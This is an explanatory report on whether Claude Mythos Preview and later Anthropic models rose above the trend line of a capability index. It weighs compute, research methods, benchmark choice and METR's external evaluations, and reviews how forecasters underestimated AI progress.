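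The company also tried removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. The trend still bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied significantly. The bend was hard to measure partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and scores near the maximum give little information about how far a model's ability exceeds the test.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the index for each earlier release date using only the data available on that day. This tests whether new models always look exceptional at first, perhaps because their developers have tested them on an unusual mix of benchmarks. If earlier models had also looked like breaks in the trend when they were new, Mythos Preview's jump would mean less. Anthropic described the analysis but did not publish its result, so outside observers cannot use it to judge the jump.

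The slope ratio is also biased because it counts only record-setting models. Ordinary models that follow an exceptional one cannot reduce the ratio until one of them beats the record. Opus 4.7, for example, was back on the old line but left the ratio unchanged because it scored below Mythos Preview. Residuals from the old line don't have this problem.

### Explanations for the jump

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Readers have to take much of this on trust from a company that would have crossed its own risk threshold if the answer had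 been different.

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity compared with having no AI, and the average answer was about fourfold. Anthropic estimates that this translates into less than a doubling of overall progress, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later said it suspected that the staff had overestimated. Mythos Preview could speed up work on its successors, but this gain cannot explain the jump, because only earlier, weaker models were available while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview.

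Another possible explanation is more training compute. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's overall computing power, that Mythos Preview used around 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be nearly 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that it would also be close to the industry's long-run trend, but it could still have been a larger step than usual for Anthropic. According to leaked information, the model belonged to a new tier above Opus, Anthropic's largest until then.

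The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes the model's advantage to its extra size, because the smaller Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old line. That inference is reasonable, but it weakened in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored about as far above the line as the Mythos models. Anthropic may have made Opus 5 larger or trained it on text from a Mythos model. If it did neither, some of the advantage must have come from methods that also work in a smaller model.

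Ramez Naam, an author who writes about technology, argued that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up can rise above its own trend while the best model in the industry stays on the industry's trend. Anthropic had been behind: Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a score of 53 on a different index, compared with 57 for the leading models from OpenAI and Google. But Opus 4.7 matched their 57 while staying on Anthropic's old trend line, so Anthropic didn't need an above-trend model to catch up. Catching up may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for how far Mythos Preview is above that line.

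Anthropic's choice of benchmarks might also explain part of the jump. A developer may prepare its models more thoroughly for the tests it watches every day, which would raise an index built mainly from those tests. Memorised answers are a less likely cause, because Mythos Preview lost little of its lead when Anthropic removed suspect coding problems.

The size of the jump also depends on the skill. Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes many tests not in the general one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead on that index. This isn't directly comparable to the five months on the general index, because the two figures come from different trend lines. But the results are consistent with Anthropic's description of cybersecurity as an area of especially large gains, which is why a specialist might have found the model more surprising than the general index suggests.

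### Whether the bend lasted

Later models can help show whether a jump above the trend line was a one-time gain or part of faster progress. If progress has become faster, each new model should be further above the old line than the last. If the gain happened only once, later models should stay about the same distance above it.

| Model | System card | AECI value | 95% interval | Position relative to the old line |
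|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 155.5 | Not given | On it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | Above it, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Above it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | Above it, by about as much as other recent Mythos models |

The value for Opus 4.8 comes from a smaller set of 11 evaluations. On the same set, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a value of 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3.

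By June, Anthropic had concluded that progress was continuing at roughly its old rate from a higher starting point. It was more cautious in July: Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend line, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". In September, it described the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time event that had moved the whole line upward.

The September figures support this. Anthropic refits the index with each new release, which lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5, so the fair comparison uses the new score. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above that after roughly three months. The gain would have been about 3.4 points on the old trend, about 7 on the 28.8-point slope, and about 17 on the 67.4-point slope.

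The steepest slope clearly did not continue. The evidence against the gentler slope is weaker, because the upper end of Mythos 5.1's interval is 9.5 points above Mythos 5's estimate. Small differences between the newest models are even less informative. Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.3 points, but the refit alone moved Opus 5's estimate by 1.4 points.

Anthropic's reading has critics. After the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused it of gaslighting readers about the risk from automated research. That dispute is about more than the index. AI's contribution could be growing even if the line is steady, because AI could be making up for research problems that are getting harder. Anthropic believes that internal use of recent models has been a key factor in keeping up the current pace.

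### Above the trend but not above the recipe

A time trend combines the effects of everything that usually changes between one model and the next: more compute, better data, better training methods and more post-training. It predicts what a typical model released on a given date would score. A prediction from the training recipe is based on what the developer actually did for a particular model, so the same model can score above one prediction and below the other.

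Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute is worth $k$ points on an index. If a developer uses $C$ FLOP when a model on trend for that date would use $C_0$, then

$$\text{residual from recipe} = \text{residual from time trend} - k \log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

This assumes that everything else in the recipe is typical for the date. With an invented value of 10 for $k$, Mythos Preview's 5.8 points could mean any of the following:

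| Compute relative to a typical model of that date | Points explained by the extra compute | Residual from recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | +5.8 |
| 2 times | 3.0 | +2.8 |
| 4 times | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 times | 10.0 | −4.2 |

A model that looks five months ahead of trend would disappoint anyone who knew that its developer had trained it with ten times the usual compute. Conversely, Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the trend line, but if Anthropic had trained it with half the usual compute, it would be 4.0 points above what its training predicted.

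New methods raise the same issue. If Anthropic is right that human research caused the jump, Mythos Preview was built using the new techniques that research produced. Anthropic's researchers may have measured the benefit of these techniques on smaller models and expected much of the gain. Outsiders, who saw only dates and scores, would see the same gain as a break in the trend.

To calculate the second kind of residual for Mythos Preview, an outsider would need its compute, the compute of the earlier Anthropic models, and a curve relating compute to the index for that family. Greenblatt's figure for Mythos Preview's compute is a guess, and *Over eight months of progress in two* found no reliable compute estimates for other recent models. The public evidence therefore can't settle whether Mythos Preview did better than its training would predict.

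### Why the measurements are getting harder

A trend test needs tasks that the newest models sometimes fail, and these are running out. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model solves nearly all of them, its time horizon is at least that long, but METR can't tell from these tasks how much longer it is.

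METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. According to the system card, METR could not use those tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, partly because of extra evidence Anthropic had shared.

Adding harder tasks creates another difficulty, because new tasks can change the trend without any change in the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports what happened when it updated its collection:

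| Model or trend | Effect of the new tasks |
|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4 | Estimates fell by 35% and 57% |
| GPT-5 | Estimate rose by 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Estimate rose by 11% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | Fell from 109 to 89 days |

When METR changed its set of tasks, progress since 2024 looked about 22% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If changing the tasks can alter the measured rate of progress this much, a claim that progress has sped up by 20% is weak unless it holds on both the old and new tasks.

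Outside testers also depend more on developers. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's public models on one of them, a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in skills relevant to AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks.

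The same model performed below expert level on two tests that required more judgement. METR suspects that feedback in much real research is less frequent and more expensive than in most tests. An index built from tests with quick, clear scores could therefore rise faster than a model's usefulness to researchers.

Anthropic has tried to measure that usefulness with CoBench, an internal test based on real problems its engineers had solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at an earlier date and must find the cause of a fault. The results don't match the general index. Mythos 5 had a higher AECI than Mythos Preview but did somewhat worse on an early run of CoBench, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic thinks the second result may be a quirk of the test, because its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work.

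By November 2026, METR was also assessing how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research as a whole. Its report appeared four days before the release of Mythos 5.2, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) linked the release to the report. Studying the company's research directly lets evaluators look for causes that a trend line through benchmark scores can't separate, but it requires the company's cooperation.

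### What people expected

Forecasts are another baseline, and recent models have often beaten them. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were the only group to expect slightly too much.

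Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. Models reached 94% by September. Specialists also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reports making predictions for the year on 14 January and finding a month later that those about software engineering were much too conservative.

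These errors are more informative about the forecasters than about any one model. If forecasters expect a trend to slow down and it continues at the same pace, every new model will beat their forecasts while staying on trend.
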